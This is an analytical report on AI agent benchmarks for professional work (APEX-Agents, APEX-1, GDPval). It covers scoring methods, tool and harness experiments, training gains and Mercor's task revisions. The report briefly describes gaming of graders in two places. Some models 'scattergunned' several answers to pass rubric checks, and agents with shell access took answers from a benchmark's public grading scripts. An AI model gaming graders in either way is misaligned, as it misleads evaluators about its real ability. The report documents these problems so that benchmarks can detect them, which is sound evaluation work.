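| Banking | 69.3% | 73.7% | 4.4 points |

These scores almost certainly come from version 1.1. The law and banking pages still refer to 160 tasks per job, as in version 1.0, but Opus 5.5's three Pass@1 scores average 73.5%, the overall score Mercor reports for it in the newsletter.

With partial credit, law comes first and banking last, as on APEX-1. Banking is also last on Pass@1, so its lead on version 1.0 didn't carry over to this newer model and revised test.

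All-or-nothing scoring also lowers other models' scores much less in banking than in law. It takes 4 to 6 points off the five leading banking scores, but about 15 off GPT-6 Astra's leading score in law. Models with high scores have less partial credit to lose, so weaker models are a useful check. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a paper about coordinating groups of agents, lists official version 1.1 banking results for seven models that passed 23.4% to 39.6% of the tasks, and all-or-nothing scoring lowered their scores by only 4 to 8 points.

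In law, the gap between mean score and Pass@1 was much larger for a weaker model. Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents*, report that a model the company Applied Compute trained on Mercor's data had a mean score of 54.8% on the version 1.0 law tasks but a Pass@1 of 26.6%, a difference of 28 points. The model may be unusual because of its special training.

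These figures suggest that, with partial credit, banking was not the four models' best job on version 1.0 either. If all-or-nothing scoring lowered their mean banking score by 8 points, it would have been about 29% with partial credit. Law and consulting would then have to average 35% to produce the overall 33.0%. For banking to reach the overall average, the drop would have to be about 12 points, larger than in any of the version 1.1 banking results above. This is an estimate, because Mercor changed the tasks and the judge between versions, but the banking rubrics remained short, with an average of fewer than three criteria per task according to Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*.

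Rubric length isn't the whole explanation, since consulting had the longest rubrics on version 1.0 and Opus 5.5 lost only 4.7 points there on version 1.1. Whether criteria fail together also matters. In one of Mercor's sample banking tasks, the agent must change two assumptions in a merger model and report eight figures from it. A mistake in either assumption could make all eight wrong, so partial credit would add little. In a sample law task, the agent calculates two companies' maximum liability for an oil spill, and it could easily get one right and the other wrong.

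By September 2026, the gap between banking scores on the two tests had nearly closed for some models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.1% on APEX-1's banking tasks, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analysts*, and 66.7% with partial credit on those in APEX-Agents. Its predecessor, Fable 5, scored slightly higher on APEX-Agents. Better models are part of the reason, but Bennett and colleagues say that clearer task specifications in version 1.1 also raised scores.

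### Model order and consistency

GPT-5 led the other three models by 2.7 to 3.9 points on APEX-1. On APEX-Agents, its Pass@1 was almost identical to those of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but its mean score was lower than theirs. Opus 4.5 had the lowest mean score of the four models on APEX-1 and the highest on APEX-Agents.

Since the four models' Pass@1 scores on APEX-Agents didn't differ significantly, GPT-5 may still have had a small advantage there.

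The changes within law are larger. GPT-5 had the highest APEX-1 law score of the four (77.9%) but the lowest on APEX-Agents (15.3%), while Gemini 3 Pro went from the lowest (68.5%) to the highest (23.9%). With 160 law tasks, the 8.6-point gap between them on APEX-Agents is unlikely to be due to chance, although striking gaps are easier to find when there are several jobs and pairs of models to choose from.

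One possible reason is that stating the law correctly earns many of the points on APEX-1, while an APEX-Agents answer also depends on finding the right facts in a client's files. But GPT-5 wasn't generally bad at working with files, since it had the highest banking score of the four models on APEX-Agents.

Scores on the same task also varied more from run to run on APEX-Agents, with an average standard deviation of 14 points across all the models in each paper, compared with 9 on APEX-1. Agents may be less consistent when they have to find their own material, but shorter rubrics would produce the same pattern, because one criterion is worth 25 points on a four-item rubric and about 7 on a fifteen-item one.

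If a model meets each of n criteria independently with probability p, the standard deviation of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). With the four models' average scores and the average rubric lengths, this is about 23 points for APEX-Agents and 12 for APEX-1. Both figures are too high, partly because tasks that a model always fails have no variation. But the predicted spread is 1.9 times as large on APEX-Agents as on APEX-1, and the actual spread was only about 1.5 times as large, so shorter rubrics could account for the entire difference.

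## Experiments that change one condition at a time

Four models scored about 31 points lower on APEX-Agents than on APEX-1 when both tests gave partial credit. An experiment can show how much of that gap comes from having to search, which the scores alone can't. In the travel budget example, a researcher could ask a model the same question twice, once with the finance department's note in the prompt and once with it somewhere in the mail. If the model did worse over enough tasks and attempts when it had to find the note, the search would have to be the reason.

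Several of the published experiments changed more than one condition at once, and most tested only one or two models. They are still better evidence about causes than comparisons between benchmarks are, because the tasks stay the same.

### Less context in the prompt

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how GPT-5 performs when GDPval prompts give less context. They cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, on average, by leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Experts then graded GPT-5's deliverables. The model did worse with the shorter prompts and struggled in particular to figure out the missing context.

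GPT-5's results with short prompts on GDPval are direct evidence that missing context lowers scores, but only part of that evidence concerns search. The reference files were still attached, and half of the public GDPval tasks have one such file or none. So GPT-5 mostly had to find a figure within a document, whereas an APEX-Agents task involves finding a document among about 166. The short prompts also left out instructions on method and format, so GPT-5 could have lost some comparisons by choosing a reasonable layout that the grader didn't expect.

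The experiment doesn't show that GPT-5 handles missing context worse than people do. The experts who produced the human deliverables had also written the requests, so they already knew whatever the short prompts omitted. Another professional working from the short prompt might have done worse too. Patwardhan and colleagues also used an earlier version of the public tasks, so the results can't be compared directly with GDPval's published win rates.

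### Searching mail and chat

APEX-Agents 1.1 tests a kind of search closer to office work. In this revision, Mercor put some of the details that determine a task's answer in mail, spreadsheets and other files. The standing instructions tell agents that useful context may be in the files and messages, but not which ones to open.

Models differed greatly in how often they searched the messages. Bennett and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 93.1% of its runs, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. Kimi K3's Pass@1 was 29.7 points higher when it searched, the largest difference for any model. For Claude Fable 5.1, the difference was 24.3 points.

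If searching caused that whole difference, and would help equally in the runs where Kimi K3 didn't search, searching every time would raise its Pass@1 by about 25 points (85% of 29.7). That estimate is probably too high, because the model chose when to search, so the finding is a correlation. Bennett and colleagues measured the difference at the level of tasks, which should reduce the effect of differences in task difficulty. But Kimi K3 may also have worked more carefully in other ways in the runs where it opened the mail. It may also have searched mainly when a request contained a hint that a message mattered, in which case searching elsewhere would help less.

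Some of the effect is very likely causal, since Mercor deliberately put necessary information in the messages, and an agent that never reads them can only guess. Searching isn't sufficient, though. Claude models searched slightly less often than Gemini models but were generally better at using what they found to pass tasks. To measure how much the need to search lowers pass rates, Mercor could run the same tasks with the relevant message pasted into the prompt.

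### A shell compared with specialised tools

Brand and Burnham suspected that the wrapped Python packages in the launch harness were holding models back, and they thought that managing so many tools made the work more complex. They expected a harness built around coding, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to do better.

*Is Bash All You Need?*, by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, tests a good deal of this. The team ran the 480 original APEX-Agents tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, keeping the harness the same and changing the tools. There were five setups:

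- **Typed tools:** 20 functions with fixed names and inputs, such as one for working with spreadsheets. The agent can't run its own code.
- **Shell:** a command line called bash, where the agent can write and run scripts.
- **Shell and typed tools:** both of the above.
- **Shell and saved scripts:** a shell with a folder that lasts from one task to the next, so that the agent can reuse scripts it has written.
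- **Restricted programs:** the agent writes Python programs that can call the typed tools repeatedly, but it has no shell.

| Setup | Opus 4.8 mean score | Opus 4.8 Pass@1 | GPT-5.5 mean score | GPT-5.5 Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 41.1% | 24.2% | 39.8% | 23.3% |
| Shell | 48.5% | 30.0% | 44.6% | 28.3% |
| Shell and typed tools | 47.2% | 29.8% | 45.5% | 29.6% |
| Shell and saved scripts | 46.9% | 28.3% | 45.9% | 29.2% |
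| Restricted programs | 40.1% | 22.3% | 37.8% | 20.6% |

Each percentage has a margin of error of about four points, but comparing the setups task by task is more precise. Across both models, the mean score was 6.2 points higher with the shell than with the typed tools, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 8.7. The shell did better in 220 of the 960 comparisons and worse in 144, and the rest were tied. Agents with the shell also used about 46% fewer tokens. An agent with a shell can open a workbook, pick out the relevant rows and do the sum in one short script, while an agent with typed tools may need several calls and has to read each result.

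Combining several actions in one step doesn't seem to be enough by itself to raise scores. Agents using restricted programs could also do this, yet they scored 1.5 points lower than agents calling the typed tools directly, a difference small enough to be chance. More calls failed with restricted programs, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit of combining actions.

The results support only part of Brand and Burnham's suspicion. These models do work better with code than with wrapped tools. But the launch harness already let agents run code, so it most resembles the setup with both a shell and typed tools. That setup's score differed from the score with the shell alone by only 0.2 points. Removing the wrapped tools from an agent that can already run code therefore saves tokens but doesn't noticeably raise its score.

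The experiment doesn't show whether managing the tools was a problem at launch. In January, agents had to find and add tools from a much larger set, and these steps made up 22% of their calls. The new study gave agents 20 tools that they didn't have to find or add. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are also newer than the launch models, whose performance may have suffered more from having tools they didn't need.

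The benefit of a shell depends on the work. Law scores hardly changed between setups. The team also tested TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company where agents use several online services and can message simulated colleagues. The shell beat typed tools by 24.6 points there, four times the difference on APEX-Agents. Some of that gap may reflect the quality of the typed tools, which the researchers wrote because TheAgentCompany doesn't provide any.

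A shell can also make cheating easier. During development, agents with a shell took answers from TheAgentCompany's public grading scripts until the researchers blocked access to them. The researchers report nothing similar on APEX-Agents, but its answer keys are also public, so anyone repeating the experiment should check for cheating.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites APEX-Agents as evidence that agents fail because of how the harness manages their work, not because of what the model knows. The APEX-Agents launch paper didn't classify failures in a way that could establish this.

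The failures in the Microsoft-led study suggest that the tools were not the main obstacle. A judge model assigned each failed run to one cause, and in all five setups the main causes on APEX-Agents were omitted requirements, misapplied professional rules or definitions, and wrong numbers or formats. Some of these mistakes could have begun with a file that the agent never opened, and the judge may have misclassified some runs. But if the tools were the main obstacle, changing them should have changed the pattern of failures more than it did.

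### Repairing the harness

Faulty tools can matter more than the choice between tools and a shell. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes repairs that Mercor and the developers of the training software SkyRL made before training two open Qwen models. They read records of failed runs to separate the models' mistakes from software problems.

The PowerPoint tool returned an empty result after every call, so agents couldn't tell whether their edits had worked. The PDF reader scrambled tables with several columns. Some Python packages were missing, and agents spent many steps finding out which were available. The team fixed these problems, pointed the model to a better PDF package, and set the harness to prompt the model to try again after a malformed tool call. The team also limited the length of tool results and warned the model when its context window was nearly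 full.

Together, these changes raised the smaller model's average training score from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training. This gain is as large as the difference between the shell and typed tools, but it came from several repairs made together, so it doesn't show which ones mattered. The missing packages may have held back agents in any setup that used code. A stronger model might have gained less, because it would have worked around more of the faults.

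### More effort and stricter instructions

A model's score also depends on how much reasoning it does and whether it checks its work. Patwardhan and colleagues ran GDPval with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and both scored higher with more effort. The experiment is fairly clean because the tasks and models stayed the same.

The next experiment used a long general prompt to try to fix GPT-5's formatting. Before submitting, the model had to convert each document to images, look at every page, run automatic checks for problems such as overlapping text, and compare the files with the request. The prompt described these checks as mandatory and included a warning that the model would fail the task if it skipped the conversion.

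GPT-5 mostly followed the instructions, and it looked at images of its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared from its PDFs, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate rose by five percentage points.

Patwardhan and colleagues attribute those five points to the prompt. In the same round of improvements, they also let the model download files from the web and had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts, so some of the gain may have come from those changes. GPT-5 looked at nearly all its work and still submitted many badly formatted PowerPoint slides, so it either didn't notice the errors or couldn't correct them.

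The rest of the improvement came from abilities GPT-5 already had but rarely used. A low score can therefore reflect what a model tends to do as well as what it can't do. Kimi K3's tendency not to open the mail may be another example. Mercor's instruction only told it where context could be, whereas the GDPval prompt required specific steps, so a stronger instruction might well have changed Kimi K3's behaviour too. Someone using the model at work could add such an instruction in a minute, but would find it much harder to supply a missing skill.

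### Written lessons from earlier tasks

Professionals get better at a job partly by remembering how similar tasks went. In *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do the same with written notes. In their study, a "skill" is a text file of instructions that an agent can open when it seems relevant, and adding one doesn't change the model itself.

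Kang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on every APEX-Agents task ten times without skills, and it passed 26.6% of the time. The same model then read up to 50 records of those runs and wrote a skill. To avoid testing a skill on the tasks it came from, the team divided the benchmark into five parts, had the model write skills from four and tested them on the fifth, rotating the parts until every task had been tested.

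The experiments tested two kinds of skill. A workflow plan lists steps in order, while an ontology describes the things an agent handles, such as records and rules, without prescribing an order. The experiments also varied which runs the model learned from. The table gives the change in pass rate, in percentage points.

| Runs used to write the skill | Workflow plan | Ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | +1.1 | +1.6 |
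| Successes and failures, with results | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| The same successes and failures, without results | +0.4 | +0.9 |

These gains are tiny. Only the two largest were statistically significant, and the tests didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Ontologies may have done better because the model wrote a separate one for each job, but only one workflow plan for all three. The comparison runs were also earlier, so an unannounced change to GPT-5.4 in between could have affected the results. However, the study included 14,400 runs using skills, so it would probably have detected a substantial benefit.

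Saved scripts gave a similar result in *Is Bash All You Need?*. Agents reused their own tools for extracting text and searching spreadsheets in many later tasks, but scored no higher than they did with an ordinary shell. Reusable procedures may help little on APEX-Agents, where one task requires a valuation and the next a tax opinion. On ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of customer and employee support requests with more repetitive procedures, the best skills in Kang and colleagues' study raised the pass rate by 3.8 points.

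### Training on similar tasks

Training has had much larger effects than written notes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mercor and SkyRL used this method to train Qwen3.5-397B, the larger of their two models, on 1,928 tasks of the kind Mercor sells. Its Pass@1 on APEX-Agents rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. None of the training tasks or worlds appears in the benchmark, so the model can't have memorised the answers from them.

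*Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that used even less data. The company Applied Compute trained the open model GLM 4.6 on 874 tasks from 50 separate worlds. The model's overall Pass@1 nearly doubled from 3.8%, and its Pass@1 in law tripled.

In one law task, the agent had to decide whether a company's payments to shareholders complied with US tax law, which requires this type of company to pay shareholders in proportion to their stakes. The original model found the shareholder and payment records, assumed the amounts matched, and wrote a professional-looking memo approving the payments. The trained model read the relevant sections of the tax code, used Python to check the payments, and found that one shareholder had been overpaid. Mercor chose this example, so it may not be typical, but it shows that an agent can find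 the right files and still fail to check them against each other.

Applied Compute then trained GLM 4.7 on nearly 2,000 tasks. Foody and colleagues report that the trained model used code in 98% of its runs, up from 19% before training, and averaged 43 steps instead of 72. The original model often got stuck repeating broken tool calls, so some of the gain came from learning to work in Mercor's environment. Repairs to the harness can also help with this. Mercor estimates that its repairs for the smaller Qwen model helped about as much as one pass through the training tasks.

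Two differences between the original and trained GLM 4.7 runs make the gain from training hard to interpret. First, the original model ran in a richer harness. Mercor says this harness often improves scores, so the comparison may understate the gain, but Brand and Burnham suspected that it lowered them. Second, the trained model's final answers were about three times as long, at 1,956 tokens instead of 631. Foody and colleagues considered this increase moderate and took it as a sign that the model wasn't merely scattergunning. They also pointed out that the original model often replied briefly that it couldn't find the files. But in July 2026, Mercor found that its judge was rewarding scattergunned answers from other models. Without regrading the answers, it is hard to rule out that some of GLM 4.7's gain came from the same grading problem.

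The largest reported gain is the least documented. Mercor (2026) announced in June that a training method from the company Trajectory had raised GPT-OSS-120B's pass rate on APEX-Agents from 5% to 25%. The starting figure is consistent with the model's 4.7% at launch, and 25% would have put it level with the best models in January. AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Trajectory's co-founder Ronak Malde, describes the method and reports that it worked better than reinforcement learning for a model of this size, but doesn't give scores.

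Trajectory's method gives feedback on each step, where reinforcement learning usually gives one score for the whole attempt. It works roughly as follows:

1. The model attempts a task without help.
2. A second copy of the model receives a hint about the task and goes through the first copy's attempt.
3. At each point, the second copy estimates which words should come next.
4. Training moves the unaided model towards those estimates.

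According to Malde, this became unstable in runs of 50 to 100 tool calls. The unaided model drifted from what its better-informed copy would have done, and the constant corrections taught it to hesitate, so it used words such as "wait" and "but" more and more. Trajectory responded by adjusting how much the model learned from each step, based on how far the two copies disagreed.

Hints can also give the second copy the answer, in which case the model may learn to produce it without investigating. Trajectory tries to prevent this by rewriting hints, for example from "the login token has expired" to "look at the logs".

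For APEX-Agents, it therefore matters a great deal whether Trajectory trained and tested on separate tasks. A model trained with hints on the 480 public tasks could learn their answers and score well without getting better at finding information. Neither Mercor's announcement nor the write-up says which tasks Trajectory used. Both companies also benefit from a good result, since Mercor sells training tasks and Trajectory, according to AI Engineer's *Trajectory*, sells a platform for this kind of training. The rise from 5% to 25% is plausible given the other experiments, but it is weaker evidence than the Qwen results, for which Mercor and SkyRL published the training script, the models and the test-run records.

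### Do the gains carry over to other work?

Mercor and SkyRL tested their trained Qwen models in a different harness, OpenCode, which gives an agent code and file tools but none of Mercor's applications. Most of the improvement on APEX-Agents remained, so the models had learned more than how to operate one set of tools. The smaller model kept more of its gain, perhaps because it had come to rely on code during training, while the larger one still mostly used Mercor's tools.

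Both models also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks done from a command line. But their scores and GLM 4.7's didn't change significantly on two sets of difficult exam questions, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA. This suggests that training mainly taught the models to work through long tasks with files and code, and added little general knowledge. The models may also have gained specialist knowledge of law or finance, which those exams barely cover.

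None of these tests includes professional tasks written outside Mercor. People in Mercor's network wrote the training tasks, which share the benchmark's jobs, rubrics and type of workspace. A model could learn what Mercor's experts usually ask for and how they like an answer stated, which would help it less with a real client than on the benchmark. GDPval would be a better test of the trained models because its tasks come from other experts and its graders judge whole deliverables.

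Such a test is most important for Trajectory's method. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) reports that the technique underlying this method can speed up learning within the trained area, but doesn't prevent a model from losing older abilities and can fail on unfamiliar tasks. Trajectory has modified the technique, so its model may not have these problems, but a higher APEX-Agents score wouldn't show whether it does.

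## Audits, revisions and repeat runs during 2026

The top score on APEX-Agents began to rise within weeks of the launch. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 29.8% of the tasks with a single attempt and about 45% with several, according to AI News' *Maybe AI agents can be lawyers after all* (2026). Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had passed 18.4%. By late November the top score was 84.2%, but Mercor had switched to version 1.1 in between.

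| When | Leading model | Score | Version | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 1.0 | Mercor |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.8% | 1.0 | Mercor |
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.5% | 1.0 | Google |
| Spring or early summer | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6% | 1.0 | Mercor |
| 8 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 1.1 | Mercor |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 1.1 | Mercor |
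| Late November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% | 1.1 | Mercor |

The 33.5% is the least certain entry. It comes from LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. The site marks it as the developer's own figure and doesn't name the measure.

All of Mercor's scores in the table are Pass@1. Gemini 4 Argon's 82.4% appears on a Mercor chart with "Pass@1" on its axis. The November figures must use the same measure, because the best law score Mercor showed then was 76.7%, below the mean score of 88.9% it had reported for law in September.

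Carbon's lead over Argon is well within the margin of error, which is 4.3 points for each model. A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, leads the consulting tasks with 95.3%. It isn't among the top three in banking, where the third-place score is 80.9%, so its overall score is at most about 83.4%.

The summer scores are incomplete. In early July, Mercor discovered that some models were scattergunning, or giving several answers where the task has one. Bennett and colleagues explain that Mercor then removed those models' scores from the leaderboard or didn't publish them.

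### How scattergunning raises a score

Suppose a bank wants to value a company that earns $20 million a year. Five similar companies sell for 8, 9, 10, 11 and 17 times their yearly earnings. The median of these multiples is 10 and the mean is 11, so the company is worth either $200 million or $220 million. According to an email in the project files, the team always uses the median. The rubric's only criterion is that the answer gives the value as $200 million.

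Three agents attempt the task:

- The first reads the email and answers $200 million. It passes.
- The second doesn't read the email, uses the mean and answers $220 million. It fails.
- The third doesn't read the email either. It answers that the company is worth $200 million on the median and $220 million on the mean. It passes.

The third agent did no more research than the second. It passed because the criterion only requires the right figure to appear in the answer, and the rubric has no penalty for a wrong figure beside it. The advantage of listing every figure over guessing grows with the number of open choices. If the same task also required a choice between two definitions of earnings, there would be four possible values. An agent that guessed would pass a quarter of the time, while one that listed all four would always pass.

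Bennett and colleagues give a similar example from leveraged buyouts, where a banker wouldn't usually submit one set of calculations using the mean and another using the median. They accept that several answers are arguably correct when the files leave the question open. Mercor therefore couldn't fairly penalise hedging until it had made sure that each task had one right answer that an agent could identify.

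### What Mercor changed in version 1.1

Mercor's experts audited the tasks three times. In the first two audits, they checked that each task had a single, well-specified answer. In the third, they checked whether the information that settled the answer was where someone could fairly be expected to look. Mercor added missing details to the files and messages rather than to the request, because a manager doesn't usually list every convention when asking for work. It kept 80 tasks for each job.

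| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 480 | 240 |
| Worlds | 33 | 31 |
| Criteria per task | 4.06 | 3.98 |
| Tasks that require a file | 58 (12%) | 34 (14%) |
| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Criterion with a scattergunned answer | Met if one answer is right | Not met |
| Runs per task | 8 | 3 on the current leaderboard |

Both missing worlds are banking worlds, and they may be the two that relied on external company filings and market data. Of the 34 tasks in Mercor's new dataset that require a file as output, 20 are in banking. A quarter of the banking tasks require one, compared with 5% of the consulting tasks.

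Mercor also improved the agent's software. It searched 26,302 earlier runs for the Python packages that models had tried to use, and installed every package that came up at least 25 times. The standing instructions now define scattergunning, forbid it, and warn that a scattergunned answer will receive a zero.

To build the new judge, Mercor's researchers hand-labelled 1,407 criteria from 337 runs. They used most of these to improve the judge's instructions with GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work best. They tested the result on the remaining 354 criteria.

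When an answer offers several guesses to meet one criterion, the judge gives a zero for that criterion only. Under Pass@1, though, a single zero is enough to fail the task.

Bennett and colleagues say that the difference between a hedge and an acceptable note is often subtle, and that human graders disagreed about it. For example, an agent might write that the company is worth $200 million and add in brackets that using the mean would give $220 million. Most bankers would accept that, because the agent has committed to one figure.

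On the 354 test criteria, the new judge had a false negative rate of 8.0%, compared with 5.3% for a judge without the special instructions, so it more often rejected criteria that it should have marked as met. Bennett and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off for catching far more scattergunning, and they report that the new judge was more accurate than human graders were on average.

The judge's mistakes probably lower the leading models' scores by a few points at most, although its error rate on the test criteria was 8.0%. The benchmark requires an answer to meet every criterion, so if the judge made independent errors at that rate, a perfect answer to a task with four criteria would pass only 72% of the time (0.92⁴). But Gemini 4 Carbon passed 84.2% of the tasks. In consulting, where rubrics average 4.34 criteria, Gemini 4 Neon passed 95.3%, which would be possible only if the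 judge wrongly rejected no more than about 1% of the criteria it met (0.953^(1/4.34) is 98.9%). The test criteria were probably harder to grade than most, since Mercor collected them to deal with scattergunning.

The new judge, which penalized scattergunning, lowered the Pass@1 of some older models by more than 20% compared with a judge that ignored it, even though the instructions had warned them about it. Most of the newest models lost nothing, but a few lost a little and occasionally fell behind older models that avoided scattergunning.

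### How much the revision raised scores

Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, because Mercor changed the tasks, files, instructions, software and judge at the same time. Bennett and colleagues say that the clearer tasks raised scores overall, while the new judge lowered some scores. To measure the combined effect, someone would have to run the same models on both versions with the same settings. The published scores allow only a rough version of that comparison.

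GPT-OSS-120B passed 7.8% of the law tasks at launch and 12.2% in the September law results, which almost certainly come from version 1.1. The model hadn't changed. The 4.4-point gain could be due to chance, because the new version has only 80 law tasks.

A stronger model seems to have gained much more. In September, GPT-5.5 averaged 83.2% on the law tasks. In the Microsoft-led study of agents' tools, its best mean score on all of version 1.0 was 45.9%. If it had also scored 83.2% on the law tasks in that study, it would have averaged only about 27% in banking and consulting, which is hard to believe. But part of the gap is probably due to the study using a different harness and GPT-5.5's default reasoning effort, while Mercor used the highest setting.

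It makes sense that the revision would help strong models more. If the answer depends on an unwritten convention, every agent has to guess. Once the convention is in an email, an agent that can find and apply it will pass, but a weak agent may never open the email or may still get the calculation wrong.

Bennett and colleagues write that Claude Fable 5.1 "remains" in first place, so it had apparently led version 1.0 as well. If it scored above Gemini 3.5 Flash's 49.6% there, the revision raised its score by less than 19 points. But if Mercor had already removed Gemini 3.5 Flash's score for scattergunning, Claude Fable 5.1 could have led with a score below 49.6%, and the increase could have been larger.

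The rise of about 60 points since January can be divided in a similar way:

- From 24.0% to 49.6%, the score rose 25.6 points on version 1.0.
- From 49.6% to 68.6%, it rose 19.0 points while both the leading model and the benchmark changed.
- From 68.6% to 84.2%, it rose 15.6 points on version 1.1.

About two-thirds of the rise therefore happened within one version or the other. Better models are the most likely cause of most of that share, although scattergunning may have inflated the last scores on version 1.0. A one-point gain also represents a different amount of progress on each version.

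Dropping bad tasks could explain the middle step without any change in ability. If 28% of the original tasks had been impossible to pass because of unclear requests or faulty rubrics, a model that passed 49.6% of all the tasks would have passed 69% of the sound ones. There is no evidence that the share was this high, but it could have been, since at launch GPT-5.2 failed 60% of the tasks on all eight attempts.

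### Results over four attempts

Mercor also reported that GPT-6 Astra had the highest Pass^4 on the revised tasks, passing 56.3% of them on all four attempts. Fable 5.1 had the highest Pass@1, at 68.6%, so Astra's was no higher than that. If Mercor made four attempts at each task, at least 82% of Astra's successful runs (56.3/68.6) were on tasks that it passed every time.

This is a useful level of reliability, but a firm wouldn't know in advance which tasks belong to the 56.3%. Astra also had a lower Pass@4 than other models with a similar Pass@1, meaning that it solved fewer tasks at least once in four attempts but was more dependable on the ones it could solve.

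The gap between Pass@4 and Pass^4 is wider on version 1.1 than on version 1.0. Bennett and colleagues found that a model would sometimes look for the missing details and interpret them correctly in one run, then not look for them in another. Moving the details into messages may therefore have made results less consistent, because passing now depends more on whether the agent looks. The researchers consider the wider gap an improvement in the benchmark because it reveals a weakness that would matter at work.

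### Repeat runs by Artificial Analysis

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark, APEX-Agents-AA, which still uses the original tasks. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, this version leaves out two banking worlds that depend on outside services, which reduces the 480 tasks to 452. Each model attempts every task three times in the company's own harness, Stirrup, with a limit of 200 turns instead of 250. As at launch, agents get Mercor's workplace tools and have to add them to a toolbelt, and the judge is Gemini 3 Flash on its low reasoning setting. The score is Pass@1.

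Two models allow a comparison with Mercor's results on version 1.0.

| Model | Mercor | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.8% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6% | 47.1% |

Opus 4.6's second score comes from a list that Doroshenko published in a newsletter in the spring. The missing worlds could explain about half of its 3.2-point gain. If Opus 4.6 had failed all 28 of the missing tasks in Mercor's run, leaving them out would have raised its score from 29.8% to 31.6%. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell by 2.5 points. Differences this small are normal with about 450 tasks, so the results are good evidence that Mercor's scores on version 1.0 don't depend on Mercor having run the test.

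In late November, Qwen4 Max led Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* with 59.1%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 47.1% and Qwen3.8 Max with 42.4%. None of the leading models on Mercor's own board is in this top three, most likely because Artificial Analysis hasn't run them on these tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 84.2% of the revised tasks, so it would probably pass more than 42.4% of the originals.

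Qwen4 Max's result is the best evidence that models have improved on the original test. It is 35 points above January's best score, with nearly the same tasks, the same judge and no new hints in the files. That gap may overstate the improvement, because this judge doesn't penalise scattergunning and the tasks had been public for months. It could also understate what the best models can do, if the Gemini 4 models and the newest Claude models are missing.

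### GDPval with AI judges

Artificial Analysis also reruns the 220 public GDPval tasks, but without the human deliverables. In GDPval-AA, models work in Stirrup with web access and a code environment. An AI judge then receives two models' deliverables for the same task, without the models' names, and picks the better one. The results become Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. If one model is rated d points above another, its expected share of wins is

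1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) gave Opus 4.6 a rating of 1606, nearly 150 points above GPT-5.2. Under the rating formula, a 150-point lead means Opus 4.6 should have won about 70% of comparisons between the two.

These ratings show which model does better work but not whether the work is as good as a professional's. Brand and Burnham make this point, though given Opus 4.6's lead, they thought it might beat GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% if OpenAI tested it against human experts.

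Ratings from different months may not be comparable. In February, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge. Artificial Analysis now uses a panel of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which should reduce favouritism, and anchors the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Opus 4.6's February rating of 1606 therefore doesn't mean that it was slightly better than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Mercor's run of GDPval uses the same harness but a different scoring method. Mercor leaves out seven tasks that involve video or archive files and has Gemini 3 Flash grade the other 213, with four runs each. An earlier Mercor leaderboard covered all 220 tasks and had a top score of 79.9%. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 88.3%, and fifth place was 1.7 points lower.

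The 88.3% can't be compared with the 84.9% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 in April, because the 84.9% is how often the model beat or tied human experts.

### New tasks in GDPval Extended

Mercor has also written 132 new tasks in the style of GDPval, which it calls GDPval Extended. According to Mercor's November results, the top five models on the new tasks all scored lower there than on the original GDPval tasks.

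| Model | Original tasks | New tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9% | 76.4% | 9.5 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 75.8% | 12.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.5% | 70.9% | 15.6 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 87.0% | 70.0% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | 68.7% | 17.9 points |

Mercor labels the lower figure as the score on the "extended benchmark". The extended scores on GDPval presumably cover only the new tasks, because those on another extended test, Humanity's Last Exam, cannot cover the old and new questions together. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 44.9% on that test's 2,158 original questions and 70.7% on the extended test, which adds 447 questions. Even if it had answered every new question correctly, it would have scored only 54% on both sets together.

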